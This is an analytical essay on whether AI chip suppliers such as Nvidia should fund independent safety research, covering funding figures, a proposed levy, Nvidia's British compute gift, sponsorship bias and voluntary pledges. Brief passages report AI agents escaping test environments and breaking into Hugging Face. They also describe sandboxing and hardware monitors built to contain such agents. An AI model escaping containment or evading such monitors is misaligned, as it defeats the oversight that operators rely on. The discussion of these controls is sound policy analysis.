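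This also better answers the question about electricity companies. A processor built for AI data centres is more closely connected to the dangers of AI than electricity is. A chip maker can also ask questions before it accepts an order, whereas the law in many places obliges an electricity company to serve anyone who pays. The difference would shrink if an electricity company could set terms in a special contract with a developer.

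Leverage mostly gives a supplier a reason to use its influence, though, and asking a developer questions costs very little. The UN Principles tell a company with too little leverage to seek more. That supports a small duty to pay for better containment tests, which also follows from careful selling, but not a duty to fund safety research in general.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young took a broader view in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She wrote about harms such as sweatshop labour, to which millions of people contribute by following ordinary rules and buying ordinary clothes. Young thought they all share a responsibility to help change the process that causes the harm, even if nobody deserves blame. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. A dominant chip maker has a lot of power and makes large profits,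 so it should do more than most. But Young would mainly ask it to organise with others, for example by proposing a common research fund to its competitors or supporting a law that required every chip maker to pay.

Shared responsibility does not establish how much each party should pay. Wood discusses a similar idea, that we have obligations to everyone whose work we rely on, and finds it too broad to determine what any one company owes. Young might answer that companies should agree on their shares, but until they do, each can say that it is waiting for the others.

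### Is safety research underfunded?

All of these arguments assume that safety research needs more money. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the legal scholars Eyal and Arbel call investment in safety "anemic". Spending has grown quickly since then. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of the field's main funders, add up to about $540 million in grants for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money was to come from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, was expected to give $250 million.

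These sums are rough because many are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. They also leave out spending by governments and by developers' own safety teams. A participant in the online discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that developers publish too little about their work on advanced models for an outsider to calculate the share that goes to safety.

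For comparison, Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026. The bulletin's $1.8 billion is less than 0.2% of that. This is a striking ratio, but it doesn't prove that safety research is underfunded. Most of the trillion pays for buildings and equipment, and research may simply cost less. What matters is whether another dollar would do enough good:

extra spending is worthwhile if (reduction in the probability of harm × cost of the harm) > extra spending

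Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Another $356 million of research would then be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of the catastrophe by more than about 1 in 28,000. People who take the danger seriously will find such a reduction easy to believe, unlike people who think the catastrophe is practically impossible. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because none can measure such a small change in probability.

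More money may also fail to produce much more research. MATS Research, which trains people to work on AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that the field was short of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted only about 620 full-time technical staff. If there are too few people to lead projects, a sudden increase in grants could pay for weaker work or bid up salaries. This is a reason to increase funding gradually and spend some of it on training. The concern applies less to computing time, which existing researchers could use for larger experiments.

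Huang doubted some of the alarm about AI. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, he said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In July he had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". But in March, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quoted him as saying that "warning is good, scaring is less good".

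Huang has a point about incentives, because a developer that describes its model as frightening is also advertising it as powerful, and may have a defence to sell. But Axios noted that Huang had an interest of his own, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI grows with few restrictions. Marketing also can't explain everything. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September to warn that AI could destroy humanity. A departing employee has less reason to help with the company's marketing, though Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong.

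Even if Huang were right, safety research would not necessarily be a waste. Much of it tests what models can do and whether safeguards hold, which is how we would find out that a danger had been exaggerated. By October, Huang was saying that "AI capability and safety must advance together", according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

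### Why companies pay too little

Companies may spend too little on safety research even when they agree that it is worthwhile. Suppose that a piece of research costs $1 and brings the whole industry $3, perhaps by preventing accidents that would frighten customers away. A firm that captures 20% of the gain gets $0.60, so it loses money by paying. A firm that captures 40% gets $1.20, so it makes money even if nobody else contributes. In general:

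a firm will pay alone if (its share of the gain × the industry's gain) > the cost

With these numbers, the firm profits from paying alone only if it captures more than a third of the gain. If five firms each captured 20%, none would pay alone, and the industry would miss a chance to turn $1 into $3.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group is more likely to get a shared benefit if one member is large enough to profit from providing it alone. The small members can then enjoy it for nothing. In the example, the dominant firm pays $1 and ends up $0.20 better off, while its competitors receive $1.80.

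So a dominant supplier might fund some safety research out of self-interest. Nvidia, for instance, advertised jobs for a new team that would test AI agents before their release. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* suggests the company has a commercial reason to do this, since businesses won't let an agent use sensitive data until they trust it, and every new user of AI needs chips. Friedman would not have objected to such spending, because it serves the company's owners.

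Self-interest would still leave much of the work undone. Suppose that there are three possible projects, each costing $1, and that some are more useful than others:

| Project | Gain to the industry | Gain to a firm with 20% | Gain to a firm with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| B | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| C | $1.50 | $0.30 | $0.60 |

All three projects are worth the money to the industry, but even the larger firm will pay only for project A. The table leaves out benefits to people outside the industry. If project C would also prevent $100 of harm to the public, the firm's calculation would not change. A supplier also has little commercial reason to fund research that might show that developers should slow down and buy fewer chips.

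Nvidia's incentive could weaken as well. Suppose each firm's share of the gain matched its share of the market. Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power shipped in the spring of 2026, so it would gain $1.88 from project A. With the 33.1% share that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027, it would gain $0.99, slightly less than the project costs. The two market shares measure different things, and market share is only a crude guide to who gains from safety research. But the example shows why it would be unwise to rely on one company's self-interest for long.

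### What a levy would raise

A levy, or compulsory charge, would stop companies from waiting for one another. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, which is $356 billion at an annual rate. A levy of 0.1% would therefore raise $356 million a year:

$356 billion × 0.001 = $356 million

At the rate of the October quarter, the same levy would raise about $430 million. The lower figure is a fifth of what the bulletin's funders expected to give in 2026, about seven times the $50 million of computing time that Nvidia has promised British researchers each year, and about half a day of Nvidia's net income. The levy would raise about $34 million a year from AMD's data-centre business and $67 million from Broadcom's AI chips, at the rates of their latest reported quarters.

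The company that pays a levy to the government may not bear its cost. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can probably charge nearly as much as its customers are willing to pay, so most of a small levy would come out of its profits and thus from its shareholders. Once supply caught up with demand, Nvidia could pass more of the levy on to compute providers and developers, who could pass it on to AI users. If Nvidia passed on the whole levy, a developer that bought $10 billion of chips would pay another $10 million.

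A levy on sales would miss some suppliers. Google would pay nothing on the TPUs it keeps for its own data centres, except for any of the levy that Broadcom passed on in its prices. The levy would also fall harder on companies with thin profit margins. At 0.1%, it would take less than 0.2% of Nvidia's net income but 5% of the profit of a compute provider that earned two cents on each dollar of sales.

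Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues more generally that governments should avoid taxing things businesses use to make other things. A tax on compute raises the cost of finding drugs and forecasting the weather, and a company can escape it by moving its data centres abroad. He quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. He also doubts that lawmakers could define taxable compute, since phones and video games use processors too.

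These are good objections to a high tax, but they are much weaker against a rate of 0.1%. Albrecht says that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. By that rule, a 10% tax would do about 10,000 times as much damage as a 0.1% levy while raising at most 100 times as much money. Hardly anyone would move a data centre abroad to save 0.1%. Korinek complains that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money", but he is comparing it with the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. The same amount would be a lot for safety research. The problem of definition remains, although Nvidia already reports its data-centre revenue separately.

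### Proposals so far

Politicians have proposed much higher rates for other purposes. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill, published in October 2026 and described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), would tax the gross revenue of data centres, with a higher rate for those that hyperscalers use. Wyden has not set the rates, but Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that, combined with other taxes, even a "low single-digit rate" could take more than a data centre's entire profit in some parts of the country.

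Wyden's draft may advance, because he is due to become chairman of the committee that writes tax law. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin considers Congress more likely to pass parts of the draft, especially those that remove existing tax breaks, than the whole draft. Either way, the compute providers would pay first, and Nvidia would be affected only if they bought fewer chips or demanded lower prices.

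A few proposals would tax the chips directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which would fall on data-centre operators and on companies that import or export chips. Other proposals would tax the use of AI. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, collected where people use AI rather than where the data centre stands. The surcharge is meant to protect government revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers. *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (PYMNTS, 2026) also describes the wider debate over compute taxes as a response to job losses.

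*Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists safety research among the possible uses of the revenue. But it would tax the data that developers use for training, mainly to slow them down. A small levy on hardware suppliers, reserved for safety research, would differ from all of these in both who pays and its purpose.

Another approach is to fix the share of a research budget that must go to safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would require a lot from a developer but very little from a memory company that does no AI research. It would also be harder to check than a levy on revenue, because an auditor would have to decide, for example, whether making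 an AI agent more reliable counts as safety research or product development.

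## What have suppliers given to safety research?

Without a levy, suppliers decide what to give to safety research, who receives it and on what terms. They have mostly given computing time rather than cash.

### Nvidia's gift to British researchers

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, at $50 million a year for five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* linked the pledge to Britain's ambition to lead in testing AI. Nvidia will pay for time on machines that its partner compute providers run in Britain, rather than send chips or money to the researchers.

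Most of the computing time is meant for the wider research community, but Nvidia named three groups that will receive a share. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford, works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics. Nvidia did not say how large their combined share would be, though it must be less than half.

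Nvidia has reserved the computing time for work on the safety and security of agents, but BOLD and SOFAIR have broader aims. A project that teaches an agent to cope with unfamiliar situations might make it safer, or just more useful. Nvidia did not specify in its announcement who will decide which projects qualify, or whether researchers may publish their findings without the company's approval.

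Nvidia also still had to choose the compute providers and agree on the technical design and prices. The legal notice below the announcement lists the gift's value, timing and delivery among expectations that may turn out differently. Companies listed in the United States routinely add such warnings, so this one does not suggest that Nvidia plans to back out. But a laboratory could not rely on the announcement to hire staff as it could on a signed contract. A new chief executive will also lead Nvidia for most of the five years. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the board was still looking for one in November and did not intend to bring Huang back.

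### How much computing the gift buys

For Nvidia, $50 million a year is a very small sum. Its revenue in the six months to 25 October 2026 was $212 billion, and half a year's share of the gift is $25 million:

$25 million ÷ $212 billion = 0.012%

That is about 12 cents for every $1,000 of sales. At the October quarter's rate of profit, Nvidia earns $50 million in about 100 minutes. In that quarter it paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks, more than 100 times the value of the whole five-year gift.

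The gift looks larger from a university. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the number of chips it could rent day and night is:

number of chips = $50 million ÷ (price per chip per hour × 8,760)

The answer depends on the chip and the price. Nebius, a compute provider, raised its prices on 1 October to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for the newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two lower H100 prices for mid-October, an index of actual rentals and a median of advertised prices. The November prices below are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

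| Chip | Price per hour | Kind of price | Chips rented for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | Index of actual rentals, October | 2,080 |
| H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price, October | 1,620 |
| H100 | $4.50 | Nebius's price from 1 October | 1,270 |
| B200 | $8.50 | Nebius's price from 1 October | 670 |
| B200 | $9.52 | Estimated market price, late November | 600 |
| B300 | $10.85 | Estimated market price, late November | 530 |

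A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 600 to 670 B200s can do roughly as many as 1,400 to 1,500 H100s. Nvidia has not announced which chips the researchers will use, and a large customer can usually negotiate a discount.

At Nebius's price, this gift could provide about 160 research groups with an eight-H100 server each for a year. Each server is enough to retrain a modest open model or run thousands of tests on an agent. Nobody in Britain will use the gift to train a rival to a leading developer's best model, because such a developer uses tens of thousands of chips, but safety researchers seldom need to do that. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the H100's generation. The gift would pay to rent between a quarter and two-fifths as many.

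The gift is still small beside Nvidia's business in Britain. In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the B300, in British data centres by the end of 2026. At November's price, the gift would be enough to rent about one in 230 of these chips. Two days later, Nvidia (2025) promised to invest £2 billion in British start-ups, roughly ten times the value of the five-year gift, though Nvidia can hope for a return on that investment.

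Because Nvidia stated the gift in dollars, researchers bear the risk of rising prices. Before October, Nebius charged $7.15 an hour for a B200, so $50 million would have rented almost 800 of them instead of 670. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, found that B200 rents had risen 120% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Prices could also fall over five years as newer chips arrive, and researchers would then get more computing. If Nvidia promised a fixed amount of computing instead, the risk would move to Nvidia, which is much better able to bear it.

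The gift may also cost Nvidia less than $50 million a year. Suppose that the compute providers spend half of the money on new Nvidia chips. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products, so it would recover nearly $19 million:

$50 million × 0.5 × 0.748 = $18.7 million

This saves Nvidia money only if the providers would not have bought those chips anyway and Nvidia has chips to spare. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold them to another buyer, so the gift costs it the full amount.

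### Gifts from other suppliers

In January 2024 Nvidia promised computing, software and technical help worth $30 million over two years to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US National Science Foundation programme that gives academics access to computing power. Microsoft promised the pilot $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google also contributed. The pilot's first priorities included health and the environment as well as safe and trustworthy AI, so it would be misleading to count the whole $30 million as a gift to safety research.

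Amazon and Microsoft have also joined the Alignment Project, the British AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits when the fund opened in July 2025, and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Amazon has also run a competition in which ten university teams each received $250,000 to attack or defend AI coding assistants.

Google's support is harder to measure. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money came from those four companies and several philanthropists, and the Forum announced only the total.

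| Donor | Recipient | Value | Only for safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | British researchers | $250 million over five years | Yes |
| Nvidia | US research resource pilot | $30 million over two years | No |
| Microsoft | US research resource pilot | $20 million | No |
| Amazon | Alignment Project | Up to £5 million | Yes |
| Amazon | Ten university teams | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Google and Microsoft, with others | AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million in all | Yes |

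These sums are not strictly comparable, since a cloud credit worth a million dollars at list price may cost the donor much less. The compute providers in the table also build models, so they have their own reasons to want better ways of testing them. Their gifts are therefore weak evidence that they accept any duty as suppliers. Nvidia's gift is better evidence, although Nvidia releases models too.

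Nvidia's $50 million a year in computing time is nearly 3% of what the main funders of AI safety expected to give in 2026. But a university still needs a grant to hire the person who runs the experiments, and MATS Research found that the field was already short of people who could lead them. Amazon's credits avoid part of this problem because the Alignment Project awards cash grants too. Without similar grants, Nvidia's gift will mostly help groups that already have staff.

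Suppliers also give universities computing time for AI research of every kind. Amazon's Build on Trainium programme offers $110 million worth on Amazon's own Trainium chips. It helps researchers who cannot afford to rent Nvidia's chips, and it also teaches students to write software for Trainium. Nvidia's gift will presumably benefit Nvidia in a similar way.

### Products are not gifts

Nvidia also does safety work in-house, and some of it benefits the public. But a product that Nvidia develops to sell more hardware, however useful, is not a contribution to independent research.

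OpenShell runs an AI agent in an isolated environment and enforces rules about which files, networks and programs the agent may use. Sentry watches the agent from a separate Nvidia processor, BlueField-4, which sits between the agent and the AI model that directs it. Nvidia said the work was partly a response to reports of agents that had escaped from test environments, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

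OpenShell is open-source, and other people can adapt it for Arm and Intel processors, while Sentry needs hardware that supports it. Nvidia later combined both in a design that uses its own equipment throughout. In Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, Huang said agents could "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", naming three Nvidia products. A monitor on separate hardware is a sensible precaution against an agent that can tamper with its own computer, but data centres have to buy the extra hardware.

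Nvidia's new safety team belongs mostly on the product side too. The Next Web reported, based on job adverts, that Nvidia was seeking a founding technical leader, a security researcher, an evaluation engineer and a manager. They would test agents and build tools that repair software flaws. Other companies will learn from the team if it publishes its methods and failures, but the adverts alone don't show whether it will.

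Model Risk Bench is closer to public research. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes it as a set of tools for measuring and reducing the risks of AI models. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, and released it on 1 December. Anyone can download it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built Nvidia and Microsoft's list of risks into its safety index.

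Free tests help researchers who would otherwise have to write their own. But Nvidia and Microsoft both release models that such an index can rank, and they drew up the list of risks. If they overlooked a kind of harm that their own models make more likely, the index might omit it. Outsiders can examine the tools and propose changes, which is a good safeguard if somebody has the time and money to do it.

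### Does the donor shape the findings?

Critics of company-funded research worry that it will favour the company, and the best evidence on this comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

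The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing who was receiving which treatment. Lundh and colleagues thought the bias must come from things those checks don't cover. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies tend to pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

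The comparison with AI is imperfect because a drug company sponsors tests of its own drug, whereas most research on AI agents does not test anything Nvidia sells. But some of it might. Nvidia expects the British programme to include research that uses OpenShell and Sentry, and a paper on whether Sentry stops a misbehaving agent would be very similar to a drug trial. Nvidia would also care about a study that concluded companies should deploy fewer agents, but it would care much less about which university had the better method of training agents to obey instructions.

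A donor can also influence research by choosing which questions researchers ask, even if it doesn't affect any single result. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 papers on this, mostly from medicine and related fields, and found that companies favour research on things they can sell. Nvidia's chosen topics for Britain are secure agents, the security of open models (those that anyone can download) and defences against real-world threats. These are important, and independent researchers might well have chosen them too. But Nvidia has campaigned for open models, which bring it more customers. Researchers who study the security of open models may ask how to make them secure, but not whether a developer should release a particular model at all.

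Money from technology companies is common in academic AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer scientists at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding could be determined had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this funding with the tobacco industry's support for scientists, which improved the industry's reputation, influenced what scientists studied and helped it find sympathetic experts. The funding gives technology companies an opportunity to influence research, but the figures do not show that any professor changed a finding. Technology companies may also have better reasons for giving than tobacco companies did.

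Newer evidence suggests that companies and universities study different things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. The study covers research that companies do themselves, so it doesn't prove that their gifts steer universities toward the same topics, but it does suggest what companies would fund if the choice were theirs alone.

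Secrecy about funding can damage trust in research even when the research is good, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have pushed for more openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. It may have kept that agreement, but outsiders could not check, so they had less reason to trust an otherwise useful test.

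### Keeping the donor at a distance

The usual way to limit how a donor's interests affect research is arm's-length funding, in which the donor has no say over who receives the money or what the recipients study or publish.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, for example, has studied air pollution since 1980 with funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, while independent scientists oversee the work. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to premature death. The reanalysis largely confirmed the link, although car makers had reason to hope it would not.

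American tobacco companies set up an outwardly similar arrangement in 1954, and it failed. A board of scientists awarded grants for what became the Council for Tobacco Research, but the industry's lawyers selected a separate series of "special projects", and the board itself spent much of its money on the basic biology of disease rather than on the effects of smoking. Even an honest board could do little about that if its task excluded those effects.

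One difference between the two is that a regulator paid half of the Boston institute's bills, so a funder with different interests would have objected if the research had favoured the car makers without good reason. The Alignment Project has some of this advantage, because government and company money go into one fund run by a public body. But the British government is an imperfect check on Nvidia, because ministers want the company to invest in Britain and greeted its gift as a vote of confidence in the country.

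Letting outside researchers control what they publish may not be enough to make them independent if the company controls the information. During the 2020 US election, outside academics and Meta researchers studied the effects of Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final word on what the main papers concluded, but only Meta's staff could work with the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous. He nevertheless argued in *Independence by Permission* (2023) that the project should not be a model for future research, because the academics could ask only about what Meta told them existed.

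A supplier can more easily stay out of the research when it donates computing time than when it donates data. The researcher brings her own code and questions, and does not need the donor to explain the results. Research on the donor's own products is an exception. Someone studying how an agent might get past Sentry may need technical details that only Nvidia has, and Nvidia could decide which to share.

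Because Nvidia left so many terms open, it could still make its British gift more independent of the company, and it would lose very little by doing so. The AI Security Institute or one of the public research councils could choose the projects. The contracts could guarantee that researchers may publish anything they find, including weaknesses in OpenShell, Sentry or the donated machines. They could also bar the compute providers from passing details of unpublished experiments to Nvidia. An annual list of the recipients and the chip-hours they used would let outsiders check that the gift had arrived and that most of it had gone to the wider research community, as Nvidia promised.

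Nvidia's engineers know the hardware better than anyone, so a researcher with a technical problem should still be able to ask them for help. But she must be able to ignore their advice without losing her computing time.

Donors get less in return when they give up control, so some companies may give less, or nothing. Researchers studying general questions, such as how to tell whether an agent is deceiving its user, may do well to accept a few conditions in exchange for a much larger gift. Conditions are much harder to justify for tests of the donor's own products, where the Cochrane review gives the clearest reason to expect bias.

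Even a donor with no say over how its gift is used decides whether to give again. When Nvidia's five-year donation of computing time ends, probably in 2031, some British laboratories will have planned their work around it and written their software for Nvidia's chips. In the year before Nvidia decides whether to renew, they may hesitate to publish something that would annoy the company, even if nobody there has ever asked them to be careful. Nvidia could reduce this pressure by announcing its decision two years early, or by paying a lump sum into an independent trust. A levy would avoid the pressure, because Nvidia would have to keep paying even if it disliked a result.

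## What have suppliers pledged about their own conduct?

Between 2023 and 2026, the largest of the AI hardware suppliers joined six voluntary arrangements on AI safety. None of the six commits anyone to fund independent safety research. Nearly all the promises in these arrangements concern models that the company itself develops, and none is known to restrict whom it may supply with chips or computing time.

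| Arrangement | Suppliers that joined include | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | The company's own new models |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2024 | AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Joint work on measuring and testing AI |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Samsung, Nvidia (from 2025) | The company's own models and systems |
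| EU code of practice, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | The company's own models |
| US review before release, August 2026 | Google, Nvidia | Unreleased closed models, according to press reports |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Nvidia | Advanced models that the company develops or deploys |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia and seven others joined in September. The companies promised to:

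- test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people to recognise AI-generated pictures and sound;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms to society;
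- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The two groups of companies accepted slightly different terms. In the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the model-specific promises covered only models more powerful than any already released. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every new model no better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Those terms would have required little of Nvidia, whose own models were not in that class. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any new model more powerful than the company's own previous best. These promises therefore apply to Nvidia whenever it improves on its best model, but not when it sells chips.

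The September text also recognises that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in AI, but the White House gave chip makers the same eight promises as every other company. The companies agreed to advance AI safety research, but the promise specifies no amount, deadline or recipient, so a company can keep it using only its own staff.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called the commitments "a solid start" before a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), he said that everyone who makes, uses or sells AI products is responsible for their own conduct. By that standard, a seller can do wrong but is not answerable for what its customers do. Dally also argued that no company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development, because developers abroad could turn to other hardware. If he was right, a chip maker would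 achieve little by promising to refuse dangerous customers, although those customers would struggle to get other hardware when all chips are scarce.

Dally's reassurances about AI itself have not held up. He told the senators that an AI "resides exactly where we put it" and can do only what its makers train it to do. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

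### The consortium, Seoul and the EU code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 to bring companies, universities and other organisations together to work on AI testing. NIST (2024) listed AMD and Amazon among the first members, and Nvidia is also a member. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and can contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

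This suits a hardware company better than promises about models do. When AMD joined, its president said that the company considered safety, security and privacy in designing its products. But members agree only to help with research on measurement and testing, not to change how they sell their products.

In 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus towards AI innovation and adoption, although its task groups still work on evaluation. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. A company that joined a safety project can therefore belong to a broader one two years later without having broken any promise.

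The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are stricter. Each signatory promised to decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a system if it could not reduce those risks enough. The UK government announced 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics, which makes memory for AI chips. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia joined in February 2025.

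A company that takes this promise seriously may one day have to abandon a model. But Samsung could keep the promise and still sell memory to a developer that has set no limits. The signatories also agreed to keep investing in safety evaluation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, but this covers their own ability to run tests, not grants to anyone else.

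Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the code is a way for developers to show that they comply with duties they already have under the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first signatories, but Nvidia was not. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who must give some independent evaluators free access to those models. This is the closest any of the six arrangements comes to supporting outside research, but it doesn't include funding, and companies that only make chips have no models to give evaluators access to.

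### How Nvidia scores its own models

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage serious risks. Four Nvidia employees wrote the company's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). It begins with a quick assessment that scores a model from 1 to 5 on what it is for, what it can do and how independently it acts. The highest score becomes the model's risk level. For example, a program that recognises surgical instruments scores 1 for its abilities but 3 for its purpose, because hospitals will use it, so its risk level is 3.

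| Level | Something that would put a model here | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use in shops or entertainment | Engineers record the test results |
| 2 | Ability to generate text | Engineers record the test results |
| 3 | Use in healthcare or transport | Engineers also record safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Use in defence | A detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
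| 5 | Ability to act without a user's approval | A detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Simkin and colleagues give Nvidia's own AI ethics committee as an example of an independent committee. It may be independent of the engineers who built the model, but it isn't independent of Nvidia. Nvidia can lower a model's risk level only by technically restricting what people can use it for, not by adding ordinary safeguards.

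In the detailed assessment, Nvidia gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores 64 if it is very likely, permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random.

The formula takes account of how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it arrives, but not how many people it hurts or how badly. Consider a very unlikely disaster that would be permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random:

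1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16

Now consider a fault that happens all the time but has middling values for everything else:

4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16

The disaster and the fault receive equal scores, even though the disaster might kill thousands of people and the fault might only annoy them. Simkin and colleagues warn that the exact score of a single risk means little and that comparisons are more useful, but in this case the comparison is wrong. They also add separate stress tests for the most advanced models, covering hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so Nvidia would not rely on the formula alone.

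Their worked example also has a small flaw. It shows a disinformation hazard falling from 49 to 5 once engineers add safeguards such as blocking harmful prompts, but the permitted values can't produce a score of 49, and the nearest they allow is 48. The example is labelled a template, so presumably nobody calculated the score.

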